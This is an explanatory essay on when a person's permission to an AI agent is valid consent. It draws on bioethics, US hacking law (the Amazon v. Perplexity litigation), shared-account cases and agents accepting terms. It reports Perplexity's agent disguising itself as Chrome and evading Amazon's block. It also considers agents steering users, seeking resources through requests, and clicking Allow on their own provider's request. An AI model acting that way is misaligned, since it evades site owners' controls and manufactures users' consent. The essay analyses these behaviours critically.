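# When Permission Given to an AI System Counts as Valid Consent

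## What does consent do, and what makes it valid?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts through tools, for example to read and send email, edit files, operate a web browser or pay for things. To do this for a person, it needs access to their accounts or money, which the person ordinarily gives by saying yes to a request. Permitting an agent to use an account, data, money or computing power is a *grant*, and the person who permits it is the *grantor*. Doctors, philosophers and courts have long asked when saying yes changes what another party may do. Most of their answers come from medical ethics and the law on fraud, duress and incapacity, and most predate AI agents.

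### What a person can give an AI agent

The simplest thing to give an agent is a signed-in account. The person logs in to a website, and the agent then clicks and types in the same browser window with all the powers of the account holder. Stored credentials, such as a saved password or a key file on a laptop, go further because they let the agent sign in by itself at any time. A delegated access token is usually narrower. For example, a mail provider shows the user a screen listing the permissions the agent is requesting, such as reading or sending messages. If the user approves, the provider issues the token, a long string of characters that the agent presents with each request. The agent never receives the password, and the user can cancel the token without changing the password. A user can also give the agent money, through a saved card, a prepaid balance or a virtual card with a spending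 limit. They can give it computing power by letting it run programs on their own machine, or by giving it a key to a cloud account that bills them for every server it starts.

People make some of these grants once, on a provider's approval screen or in a settings menu. They make others by answering a *permission prompt*, a message that asks the user to approve or refuse one action. A *standing permission* is a rule, set in advance, that allows a whole class of actions without further prompts. People also give a good deal of permission through plain instructions. For example, a user who writes "book the cheaper one" has presumably permitted a payment, even without seeing a prompt.

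Suppose Helen wants to go to a wedding in another city. She asks an assistant, an AI agent that a company runs for its subscribers, to arrange the trip. The assistant says it needs access to her mailbox, to find the invitation and booking confirmations, and a payment card with a 500-dollar limit, for the train and two nights in a hotel. Helen is an adult, the mailbox and card are her own, the request is accurate, she understands it, and nobody is pressuring her. She clicks Allow. The assistant is the *requester*. The company is the *recipient*, the party that the grant releases from a duty. It is doubtful that software can have duties, but a company that went through Helen's mail or charged her card without permission would certainly wrong her.

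### A power to release others from duties

When Helen clicks, she releases the company from its duty to keep out of her mailbox, at least for the purposes of the trip. Consent is the power to make that change. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, calls it a normative power and quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's much-repeated line that "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party". Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that succeeds in releasing someone from a duty.

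The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry analyzes consent as one party's consent to another's doing something *under a certain description*, so the release is narrower than Hurd's line might suggest. Helen released one company from one duty, and only for reading her mail to arrange a trip. If the company reads the same messages to build an advertising profile of her, it does something she has not permitted.

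Consent also does not require enthusiasm. Simons imagines a host who invites a dull acquaintance to dinner out of obligation, hoping he will refuse. If the guest accepts and comes, he is not trespassing. Reluctance invalidates consent only when it comes from illegitimate pressure, so Helen can dislike having software in her mailbox and still consent to it.

This permissive kind of consent differs from consent that creates duties. Healey (2019) contrasts it with consent to an authority such as a state, which lets the authority impose new duties on the people who consent. Contracts create duties too. Helen's subscription obliges her to pay a monthly fee, but her grant of mailbox access only permits the company to do what would otherwise be wrong, without placing any duty on her. The two kinds of consent are easy to confuse because sign-up screens often collect both with a single click.

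Helen's click is a *token of consent*, an outward yes. It counts as *valid consent* only if it releases the company. The philosopher David Enoch observes in *Flawed Consent* that saying "I hereby consent" is neither necessary nor sufficient, because people often consent tacitly and an explicit yes can be flawed in many ways. Millum and Bromwich (2018) describe a more basic failure in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. Daria thinks she is proposing to kiss Ezra, but Ezra thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, and he says yes. On their view, he has not given even a token of consent to the kiss. Software can cause the same failure when a permission prompt takes over the keyboard just as the user presses Enter to finish a sentence.

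Simons reports that most American courts also excuse someone who reasonably believed that the other person consented, even if the other person did not. Lawyers call this *apparent consent*, and the best-known case concerns a ship's passenger who received a vaccination. A company that gets an ordinary click from an ordinary account may therefore escape liability for acting on it, but this does not mean that the grantor permitted anything. Because software registers little besides the click, the questions of whether the company is excused and whether the grantor consented will often have different answers.

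### The five conditions, and where they came from

The conditions for valid consent developed slowly in medicine. An ancient Hippocratic text, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advised physicians to conceal most things from the patient. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that an adult of sound mind has the right to decide what happens to his own body, so a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. His opinion required consent but did not specify what the patient had to know. The Nuremberg Code, from the 1947 judgment against Nazi doctors, required that research subjects have legal capacity, free power of choice, and enough knowledge and comprehension to make an enlightened decision. In *Salgo* (1957), the case of a man left paralysed after a diagnostic procedure on his aorta, a California court held that doctors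 must disclose the facts necessary to "an informed consent", which gave the doctrine its name. In 1979 the Belmont Report, published by a US national commission on research ethics, divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness and based the requirement on respect for persons.

Bioethicists now usually work with five conditions:

- *Capacity*: the grantor is able to make the decision in question.
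- *Disclosure*: the requester or recipient tells the grantor what bears on the decision.
- *Understanding*: the grantor grasps what the grant involves.
- *Voluntariness*: the decision is free of coercion and of controlling manipulation.
- *The act of consent*: the grantor actually says yes, in words or otherwise.

Helen's grant meets all five. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of the standard history of the subject, found more agreement on these elements than on perhaps any other topic in the field. But they did not accept the list as a definition, because they thought it reflected the practices of hospitals and malpractice law. A physician who undergoes a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent even if nobody discloses anything to her. So can an engineer who built the connection between the assistant and the mail system.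 On this view, disclosure matters because it usually produces understanding. Other philosophers, including Dougherty, hold that a failure to disclose can invalidate consent in its own right.

### Authorizing, and satisfying the rules

Faden and Beauchamp are better known for separating two meanings of "informed consent". One is *autonomous authorization*, which a person gives when she intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. In authorizing, she knowingly accepts some responsibility for what follows and hands over her authority to act. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without permitting it.

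The other is *effective consent*, which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as those requiring a signed form, a witness or a waiting period. Either kind can exist without the other. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's cases, a nineteen-year-old, Carol, decides after long reflection to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where nobody under twenty-one may consent to surgery. She has authorized the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal force. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not.

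An approval screen is an institutional rule of this kind. It shows that someone who was signed in to the account pressed a button. Hospital staff used to speak of "consenting the patient" when they meant getting a signature, and a company that treats a click as consent is doing much the same.

Institutions need rules, though, and Faden and Beauchamp offer a way to compare them. One set of rules is better than another, other things being equal, if it yields more autonomous authorizations, turns away fewer people who have truly authorized the act, and lets through fewer who have not. A rule that counts every click as consent turns away almost nobody, but it lets through many people who had no idea what they were permitting. A rule that required a password and a day's wait before each payment would stop some of those people. It would also block Helen, who knows exactly what she wants and whose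 train fare may rise overnight. Faden and Beauchamp hold that such burdens can justify a looser rule, but that its defenders must make the case for it.

Scholars disagree about how much the grantor must have in mind. Faden and Beauchamp hold that she gives informed consent only if she understands that she is taking on responsibility and authorizing someone else to proceed. Simons denies this for tort law, the law of civil wrongs. He imagines an athlete who wrongly believes he can still sue over ordinary contact in a game because he never signed a release. The athlete has still consented to the contact, since he was willing for it to happen and need not know the legal consequences. Similarly, a user might click Allow mainly to make a box go away. If she was willing for the agent to read her mail, she may meet Simons's test, but on the stricter view she has perhaps acquiesced without authorizing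 anything. Simons narrows this gap by preferring to treat consent as a decision to permit something rather than a passing attitude of acquiescence. For a large grant, the stricter view seems safer, because a person who hands over her whole mailbox ought at least to know that she is handing something over.

### The same conditions in law

Each condition has some counterpart in law. In contract law, the California Civil Code's chapter *Consent* (2010) requires consent to be free, mutual and communicated. A LibreTexts textbook chapter, *Summary and Exercises*, adds adequate knowledge of the terms and the mental capacity to appreciate them. In tort law, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2023) reprints section 892B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. The newer Restatement (Third) puts capacity,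 absence of duress and absence of substantial mistake in one section, according to the contents listed in The ALI Adviser's *Torts*. In criminal law, section 2.11(3) of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal statutes, sets out when consent is ineffective. Saylor Academy's criminal law textbook quotes this provision, and the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes follow it closely. In European data protection law, article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the chapter *General provisions*, defines consent.

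| Condition | Contract | Tort | Criminal law (Model Penal Code 2.11(3)) | Data protection (GDPR 4(11)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Mental capacity to appreciate the agreement | Capacity to consent | Legally competent; able to judge reasonably despite youth, mental disease or defect, or intoxication | Not in the definition; article 8 sets an age limit for children online |
| Disclosure | No fraud | No misrepresentation that induces a substantial mistake | No deception of the kind the offence targets | "Informed" |
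| Understanding | Adequate knowledge of the terms; no mistake | No substantial mistake that the other party knows of | No separate test; covered partly by capacity and deception | "Informed" and "specific" |
| Voluntariness | No duress, menace or undue influence | No duress | No force or duress | "Freely given" |
| Act of consent | Communicated by each party to the other | Willingness, which need not be communicated | Assent | A statement or clear affirmative action |

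The last row matters most for software. Silent willingness can be enough for consent in tort, but Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* explains that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count under the GDPR.

The consequences of a failure also vary. Under the California Civil Code, consent to a contract that was not freely given stands until the wronged party rescinds it. Under the Judicial Council of California's instruction, jurors in a tort case who find such a defect must find that there was no consent. Under the Model Penal Code, consent is also ineffective if the law defining the offence aims to protect people from giving it unwisely, a ground that the medical list lacks. Invalid consent does not automatically make the other party a criminal, because the prosecution must still prove a culpable state of mind about whatever made the consent ineffective, according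 to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-235*.

### Does a medical list fit a mailbox?

The argument for carrying the list over is that both kinds of permission do the same thing. A patient and a grantor can each admit or exclude other people from some area, and each gives up part of that control. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls this area a person's legitimate domain and treats consent as governing access to private information and property as well as to the body. Dougherty says that his central claims should hold outside medicine. Faden and Beauchamp confined the term to medicine and research, but they did so on historical grounds. They granted that someone could stretch it to any substantially autonomous authorization, and the everyday examples they considered included withdrawing money from a checking account and hiring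 an agent.

One objection is that the strictness of medical consent may come from something special about bodies. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that he could move out of a badly designed house but not out of his body. Property owners also let people use their things every day without anything like a medical disclosure, and nobody thinks a neighbour who borrows a ladder should first explain its risks.

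This objection is better read as being about how demanding each condition should be. The encyclopedia concludes that consent must be more robust as an intervention becomes riskier, more private and harder to undo, and as the party carrying it out has greater conflicts of interest and less supervision. Lending a ladder ranks low on these measures, while giving access to a mailbox ranks much higher because it holds years of private letters and usually the password-reset messages for the owner's other accounts, and the company that wants access may profit from it.

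A second doubt, which is harder to answer, is whether consent protects people from risks they can't judge. The encyclopedia discusses studies of anonymized health records, where the main danger is a breach of data security. Few patients can judge that danger, so asking each of them for consent may protect nobody. Helen is no better placed to judge the chance that a malicious email will hijack her assistant. Her consent can settle whether the company wrongs her by reading her mail, but she still needs competent security to protect her from such an attack.

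### Where agents strain the list

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where thirty experts discussed the risks of AI agents. One conclusion is that existing consent mechanisms assume a single event, in which a person agrees to an action, the action takes place, and the consent is used up. An agent's task involves a series of steps, and nobody can list them all when the user agrees to it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant reservation, and the agent sends the user's address to one provider. The booking fails, but the provider still has the address when the agent moves on to another restaurant, which the user might have preferred from the start.

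Permission can be open-ended and still be valid. As Faden and Beauchamp say, people have always been able to give others broad authority to act within general guidelines. But bioethicists are wary of blanket consent to whatever a doctor thinks best, and asking an AI system to "manage my email" comes close to that.

Another problem is how often people are asked for consent. A patient may sign a surgical form a few times in a lifetime, while an agent may ask for approval many times a day. Asking again at each step, the obvious remedy for open-ended permission, makes this problem worse. Jenkins and colleagues expect it to fail as cookie banners did, because people will learn to click without reading.

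The problem with the least precedent is that the AI may be the one asking for permission. A doctor who proposes an operation usually explains it and also needs the patient's permission. Helen's assistant writes the request, words the explanation and chooses when to ask. In some designs it also decides whether to ask. Jenkins and colleagues discuss a proposal for agents to learn what their users want and check with them only when departing from the expected path. They also warn that agents may steer their users in ways that undermine autonomous choice. On Dougherty's account, a party that relies on someone's consent owes that person a fair position from which to decide, and it cannot justify itself by a yes that resulted from its own failure to provide one. This suggests that a company that benefits from the permission should not be able to avoid that duty by having its software ask.

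Consent also matters to the debate over whether AI systems will seek resources. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire money, access and computing power. The familiar examples involve theft or hacking, but agents also get these things by asking. Someone whose card number is stolen by an agent has an obvious complaint, but Helen has no such complaint if her assistant asks for a higher limit and she validly agrees. Anyone who objects to the agent's growing reach then needs some other ground. Jenkins and colleagues describe how that reach might grow as people come to trust and depend on their agents, ceding information and autonomy so gradually that they may not notice. Each grant could still satisfy all five conditions for valid consent.

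## Whose permission does an AI agent need?

Helen's click releases one company from a duty it owed to her, but her assistant's work involves other people. To book a room, it has to use the hotel's website, and the hotel may not want software there. Her mail provider keeps her messages on its servers. One message is a letter from her sister about a divorce, written for Helen alone. If Helen had connected her work mailbox, the assistant would be using an account that belongs to her employer, who lets her use it for her job.

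Each of these parties can waive only the duties that others owe to them. Helen cannot consent for the hotel to the use of its servers, and neither she nor the hotel can waive her sister's privacy. How Helen grants access also affects how many of these parties get a chance to agree or refuse. A mail provider that issues a delegated access token has agreed to let the agent in. But when an agent works in a browser where Helen is already signed in, the website's owner may not know it is there. The leading court case on AI agents and computer access involves an agent that worked this way.

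### Permitting software that has no duties

People talk about "letting the AI" read their mail. If consent works by releasing someone from a duty, and software has no duties, it is hard to see what this permission could do.

American law treats a computer program as an instrument. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" because a program cannot hold rights or incur obligations. In agency law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for someone else, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Wu infers that the provider behind the code is the party that can hold delegated authority and exceed it. According to Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, European law similarly treats software as a technical means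 of expressing a person's will, and claims over what it does are made against the people and companies around it.

This matches how people already treat animals. A homeowner who tells her neighbour that his dog may use her lawn is releasing the neighbour from his duty to keep it off, rather than giving the dog anything. Similarly, if the assistant reads the wrong folder or keeps copies of Helen's letters, her complaint is against the company.

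The harder case is an agent with no company behind it. Suppose someone downloads an openly available model and runs it on his own laptop, on his own files. Nobody else gains access to anything, so his permission releases no one from a duty. Clicking Allow is more like taking the safety catch off a power tool than consenting. It may be very unwise, but it is neither valid nor invalid as consent, at least until the agent sends something to another party. The permission prompt could be identical whether or not a company is behind the agent.

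Some philosophers think that AI systems could one day have duties of their own. Permission might then release both the software and its provider from their duties, much as a patient's consent covers both the surgeon and the hospital. The provider would still need permission because it would still have its own duty to stay out of the mailbox.

The Restatement's phrase is less helpful when two parties use the same program. In Helen's mailbox, the company is plainly using the program, since the company runs it and receives what it reads. On the hotel's website, one could say that Helen is using the program to book a room, or that the company is using it to serve a customer. American judges spent much of 2026 on the question of who is using the program in such cases.

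### Power Ventures and Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorization or by exceeding it, and obtained information by doing so. The plaintiff must also show losses of at least $5,000 in one year.

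In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a company that acted on its users' Facebook accounts with their permission. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social networks in one place. It offered users a prize for recruiting friends, and when a user clicked yes, Power had Facebook's systems send the user's friends an invitation. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address, and Power switched to other addresses.

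The court accepted that the users' clicks had arguably given Power permission at the start. After the letter, Power needed authorization both from the users, who controlled their data and pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then goes to the bank with a shotgun. The friend's permission still covers the jewellery in the box, but the bank can refuse to let the borrower in.

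*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the statute. A police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use, although his department's policy forbade searches for private purposes. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it, and a bad reason for entering does not change that. Lawyers call this the "gates-up-or-down" test. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or can also be a contract or policy.

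The ruling matters for anyone who connects a work account to an agent against the employer's policy. Wu cites *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), in which another appeals court declined to treat violations of a workplace computer policy as hacking, partly because employers can sue on other grounds. The employee is therefore probably not a hacker, but that does not make her permission sufficient. If the mailbox holds the employer's confidential files, her permission does not change the duties that the agent's provider owes to the employer, unless her job includes the authority to give outsiders access.

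### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome while using customers' accounts in Amazon's store. By Amazon's account, Perplexity refused to make its agent identify itself, and when Amazon put up a technical block in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November.

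On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case is pending. She accepted that the Assistant had the users' permission, but she followed *Power Ventures* and found that Comet did not have Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

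At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

The panel threw out the injunction on August 4. The statute applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges first read "whoever" as requiring a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be. This did not clear Perplexity, because the definition of "whoever" that they cited includes companies. They still had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers.

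They answered by looking at how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The clearest description of this arrangement came from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and several allies, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Amazon's own expert had conceded that Perplexity made no direct requests to Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. The panel concluded that the *user* accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

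Amazon had argued that this gets responsibility backwards, because Perplexity's servers steer the agent through the store. In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, it wrote that Perplexity could no more deny accessing the store than the sender of a mail bomb could blame the postman. The analogy is not very good, because the postman doesn't know what he is carrying, whereas the Comet user asked for the shopping. But it does show a weakness in the panel's test, which lets a company direct every click on a website without "accessing" it.

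The panel concluded that *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on authorization. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for asking an agent to shop. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason as the federal one, since the state law also applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

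The panel held that, on this record, Perplexity was unlikely to count as the party accessing Amazon's computers. It therefore did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorized, and it did not hold that a user's permission is enough. It expressly left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant in a way that means Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) points out that the panel did not address tort claims. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to restrict access through its terms of service.

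The most important gap for Helen concerns agents that run on the provider's servers, as her assistant does. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does too, and Wu notes that it works on its own virtual computer. When such an agent opens a hotel's website, the request comes from the provider's machine, not the user's, so the fact that decided the Perplexity case is missing.

In its petition for reconsideration, which MLex (2026) summarizes, Amazon warned that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" entering their secure systems. The court refused the petition on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

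On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling relied heavily on the record of what those servers did, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it.

By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use, which they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use what people share without seeing it.

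Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. This changes who is in the wrong. If a customer has promised Amazon not to send an agent, she can still validly permit Meta to use her account, in the sense that Meta does not wrong *her* by using it, but she breaks her promise to Amazon. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's post, asks what this means for users if they are the ones accessing the site. He worries that people could face serious liability for ignoring terms they never looked up. He also grants that server owners need some power to exclude, at least to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more than they should.

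### Can a provider inherit the user's permission?

Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test, because providers are moving their agents off users' computers. He proposes asking instead whose task the agent is carrying out. If the task is the user's, he thinks courts should presume that the provider inherits the user's authorization, wherever the request comes from.

Wu's argument starts from agency law, which lets an account holder send someone else to use the account, but only for the task and whatever is incidental to it. He then relies on *Van Buren* to argue that a user who may enter a system does not lose that right by choosing the wrong tool, and that a platform's objection to AI agents resembles the police department's rule about private searches in that case. He also thinks fairness requires a presumption, because without one, whether a purchase is a federal crime could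 depend on which machine the software runs on.

The presumption fails if the provider uses the session for its own ends. A user who asks an agent to buy something plausibly agrees to let the provider process her request on its servers, but not to let it use her login for its other commercial projects. In Helen's case, the company inherits her permission while it books the hotel. If it also used her login to collect room rates for a price-comparison business, it would be trespassing, at least in collecting those rates. Wu finds no such use in the Perplexity record. Even Comet's disguise does not trouble him, because Amazon's block targeted the customers' software and their passwords were still valid.

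Platforms can reasonably reply that they agreed to serve the customer, not her software. A gym member likewise cannot send a friend to use her membership, however faithfully the friend follows her exercise plan. Amazon has both security and commercial reasons to want to know when software is using a customer's account. Constantin reports that it complained about agents skipping the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Wu's rule would also require the platform to prove that the provider was serving its own interests, although the platform never sees the user's instructions. Wu concedes this difficulty but answers that platforms can examine the requests reaching their servers and obtain other evidence through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. This would be slow and expensive, and those requests might not show that a provider had quietly reused what its agent saw.

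The Supreme Court has not decided whether a block aimed at a kind of software is a gate or only a rule about how to behave once inside, and much depends on the answer. Wu calls Amazon's block a terms-of-service limit "dressed in code". But a website can hardly exclude an agent that uses a valid password except by recognizing the software, so on his view a website could never put up a gate against such an agent.

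Under Wu's approach, platforms can still close accounts, block traffic and sue for breach of contract. He notes that Amazon has apparently never closed anyone's account for using the Assistant, and that Amazon runs its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites. He mainly argues that criminal hacking law is the wrong tool for a commercial dispute, which seems right. But that doesn't make the platform's permission unnecessary, and Wu himself expects platforms to keep giving or refusing it by contract. The presumption can also pass on only the permission the user validly gave, so a provider that tricked her into connecting the account should receive no permission.

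### People who never said yes

The sister who wrote to Helen about her divorce has no account with the assistant's company and will probably never hear of it. American law has well-developed rules for a similar problem, which arises when police want to search a shared home.

In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), officers arrested William Matlock in his front yard and then asked a woman who lived in the house whether they could search it. She agreed, and they found almost $5,000 in a bedroom she shared with him. The Supreme Court held that she could consent because she had common authority over the room, which comes from joint use and control rather than ownership. Someone who lives with others assumes the risk that one of them will let people in.

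*Georgia v. Randolph* (2006) added a limit. Janet Randolph invited the police into the family home, but her husband Scott was there and refused. The Court held that the search was unreasonable as to him. Justice David Souter reasoned from ordinary social expectations, under which a visitor invited by one occupant would not feel free to enter while another stood at the door telling him to stay out. The Court admitted that it was drawing a fine line, because an occupant who is asleep in the next room and is not asked loses his chance to object. It made an exception for cases in which police remove someone to avoid hearing his objection.

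Something like this works fairly well for shared accounts. If a couple share a photo library or a bank account, either of them can probably let an agent see it, but if one has said no, the other's yes should not be enough. In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a woman who shared a computer with a man could not consent to a search of his files, because he protected them with a password she did not have. The same limit would presumably apply to a family plan with separate logins.

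An approval screen appears only to whoever is signed in. Like the sleeping occupant, every other account holder goes unasked, though nobody decided to exclude them. A provider could easily notify them and wait a day before connecting a joint account. If it skips this step because some of them would refuse, its conduct is uncomfortably close to that of the police officer who removes the objector before asking for consent.

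Helen's sister, by contrast, has no control over Helen's mailbox. She gave the letter away, and Helen may reread it or perhaps show it to her husband. The search cases apply to her only through the idea of assumed risk, and the risks people assume depend on what they expect. Someone who writes an email knows the recipient might forward it, but it is much less clear that someone who wrote one in 2015 accepted that a company's software would read it along with ten years of other mail. The cases also concern what police may reasonably do, and the law can excuse a search without supposing that the absent person agreed to it. Helen's permission therefore does not change the company's duties to her sister. Helen might also wrong her sister by passing on something her sister told her in confidence.

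Wiretap suits over AI notetakers raise the same problem for live conversation. A notetaker is an agent that joins an online meeting, records it and writes a summary. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no account with the notetaking company Otter.ai, sued it, alleging that it recorded a meeting he attended and used such recordings to train its systems. Federal law generally permits recording if one participant consents, but California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, so a host there cannot consent for the other participants.

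Courts applying California law also have to decide whether the software company is a separate listener or part of the participant who uses its software. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), which Wu cites in support of his proposal, a federal court treated a vendor as an extension of its customer because it did not use the recordings for its own purposes. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another court asked whether the vendor was *capable* of using them that way. Under the *Noom* approach, a company whose AI agent only writes the summary is like a tape recorder, not a separate listener. Under the capability test, most companies that process conversations on their own servers would probably be third parties, even if they never used the conversations for training.

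The capability test seems better suited to people who never agreed. They have no contract with the company and no way to check what it does with their words, so a rule that depends on the company's good behaviour gives them little protection. Wu's question about whom the agent is acting for makes more sense for the user who chose the company.

### When the agent clicks "I agree"

An agent that books a hotel will eventually have to agree to a website's terms. People have long made agreements on behalf of others, and Rida explains how European law applies this practice to software. If the agent only fills the cart and the user confirms the purchase, this is an ordinary online purchase. If the agent accepts by itself, the user is bound only when it acts within a mandate, which is authority that the user has given it and that holds against third parties. The website must also follow the usual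 rules for online contracts, such as letting the customer review the order and correct mistakes. If an agent exceeds its mandate, the user can generally refuse to be bound, unless the other side had good reason to think the agent was authorized.

A hotel has little way of knowing what Helen told her assistant. Rida sees a partial solution in eIDAS 2, the European Union's updated rules on digital identity, which create an electronic wallet for certified statements about a person. One such statement could say that the holder may spend up to €100 on someone else's behalf, and a merchant could check it before accepting the order. This system was still being built as of Rida's article in December 2025.

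American law is more permissive about the form. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two parties' software make a contract even if no human looked at the terms. Federal law also requires the software's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind, which again depends on what she authorized.

A person can be bound by a contract, though, without consenting to everything in it. Suppose the hotel's terms allow it to sell guests' travel histories. Helen may owe the price of the room because she told the assistant to book one, but she probably has not permitted the sale of her data, since neither she nor any person acting for her knew about it. Rida notes that mistake, fraud and duress still invalidate consent when an agent does the clicking, and says the law should keep judging them by the standard of a human consumer, without expecting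 more expertise of her because she had help. Otherwise, a company could hide a term where only software would read it and then argue that the customer's software had read it.

An agent's click is hardest to defend when it benefits the agent's own provider. While planning Helen's trip, the assistant might reach a screen that asks her to let its provider read her calendar as well. The assistant controls the browser, so it could press Allow, and the provider would then have a token of consent that its own software produced in answer to its own request. In ordinary agency law, an agent may not deal with the principal on its own behalf unless the principal agrees, and Rida reports that in Europe a mandate fails where the third party knows that the representative is abusing it. Here the third party is the company that runs the representative, so it can hardly claim not to know. Unless Helen had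 already agreed to share her calendar, the click gives the company no permission.

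## What must the person granting access be told?

Helen's assistant asked for access to her mailbox and a card with a 500-dollar limit, and explained what it would use them for. It did not mention that a malicious email might hijack it, or that she could forward the few messages it needed instead of giving it access to all her mail. Doctors must also decide what to mention when they propose an operation, and patients who learned of a risk too late have been suing them for about a century.

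### Three standards of disclosure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three legal standards for what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires what doctors in the field usually mention. The reasonable person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. The individual standard requires whatever the particular patient would find relevant, even if her idea of a good life is unusual.

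The classic statement of the reasonable person standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury, who was nineteen, had spinal surgery for back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, did not warn him that about one percent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice, partly because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

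The judges held that a doctor must disclose *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider significant. A small chance of death or serious disability can be material. Doctors need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, or those the patient has already discovered. The judges rejected the test most American courts used at the time, which was whether other doctors mentioned the risk. They doubted that doctors had any real custom on the matter, and suspected that witnesses to it would just be giving their own opinions. More fundamentally, they thought a professional standard would let doctors decide how much patients could know about a choice that belongs to the patients.

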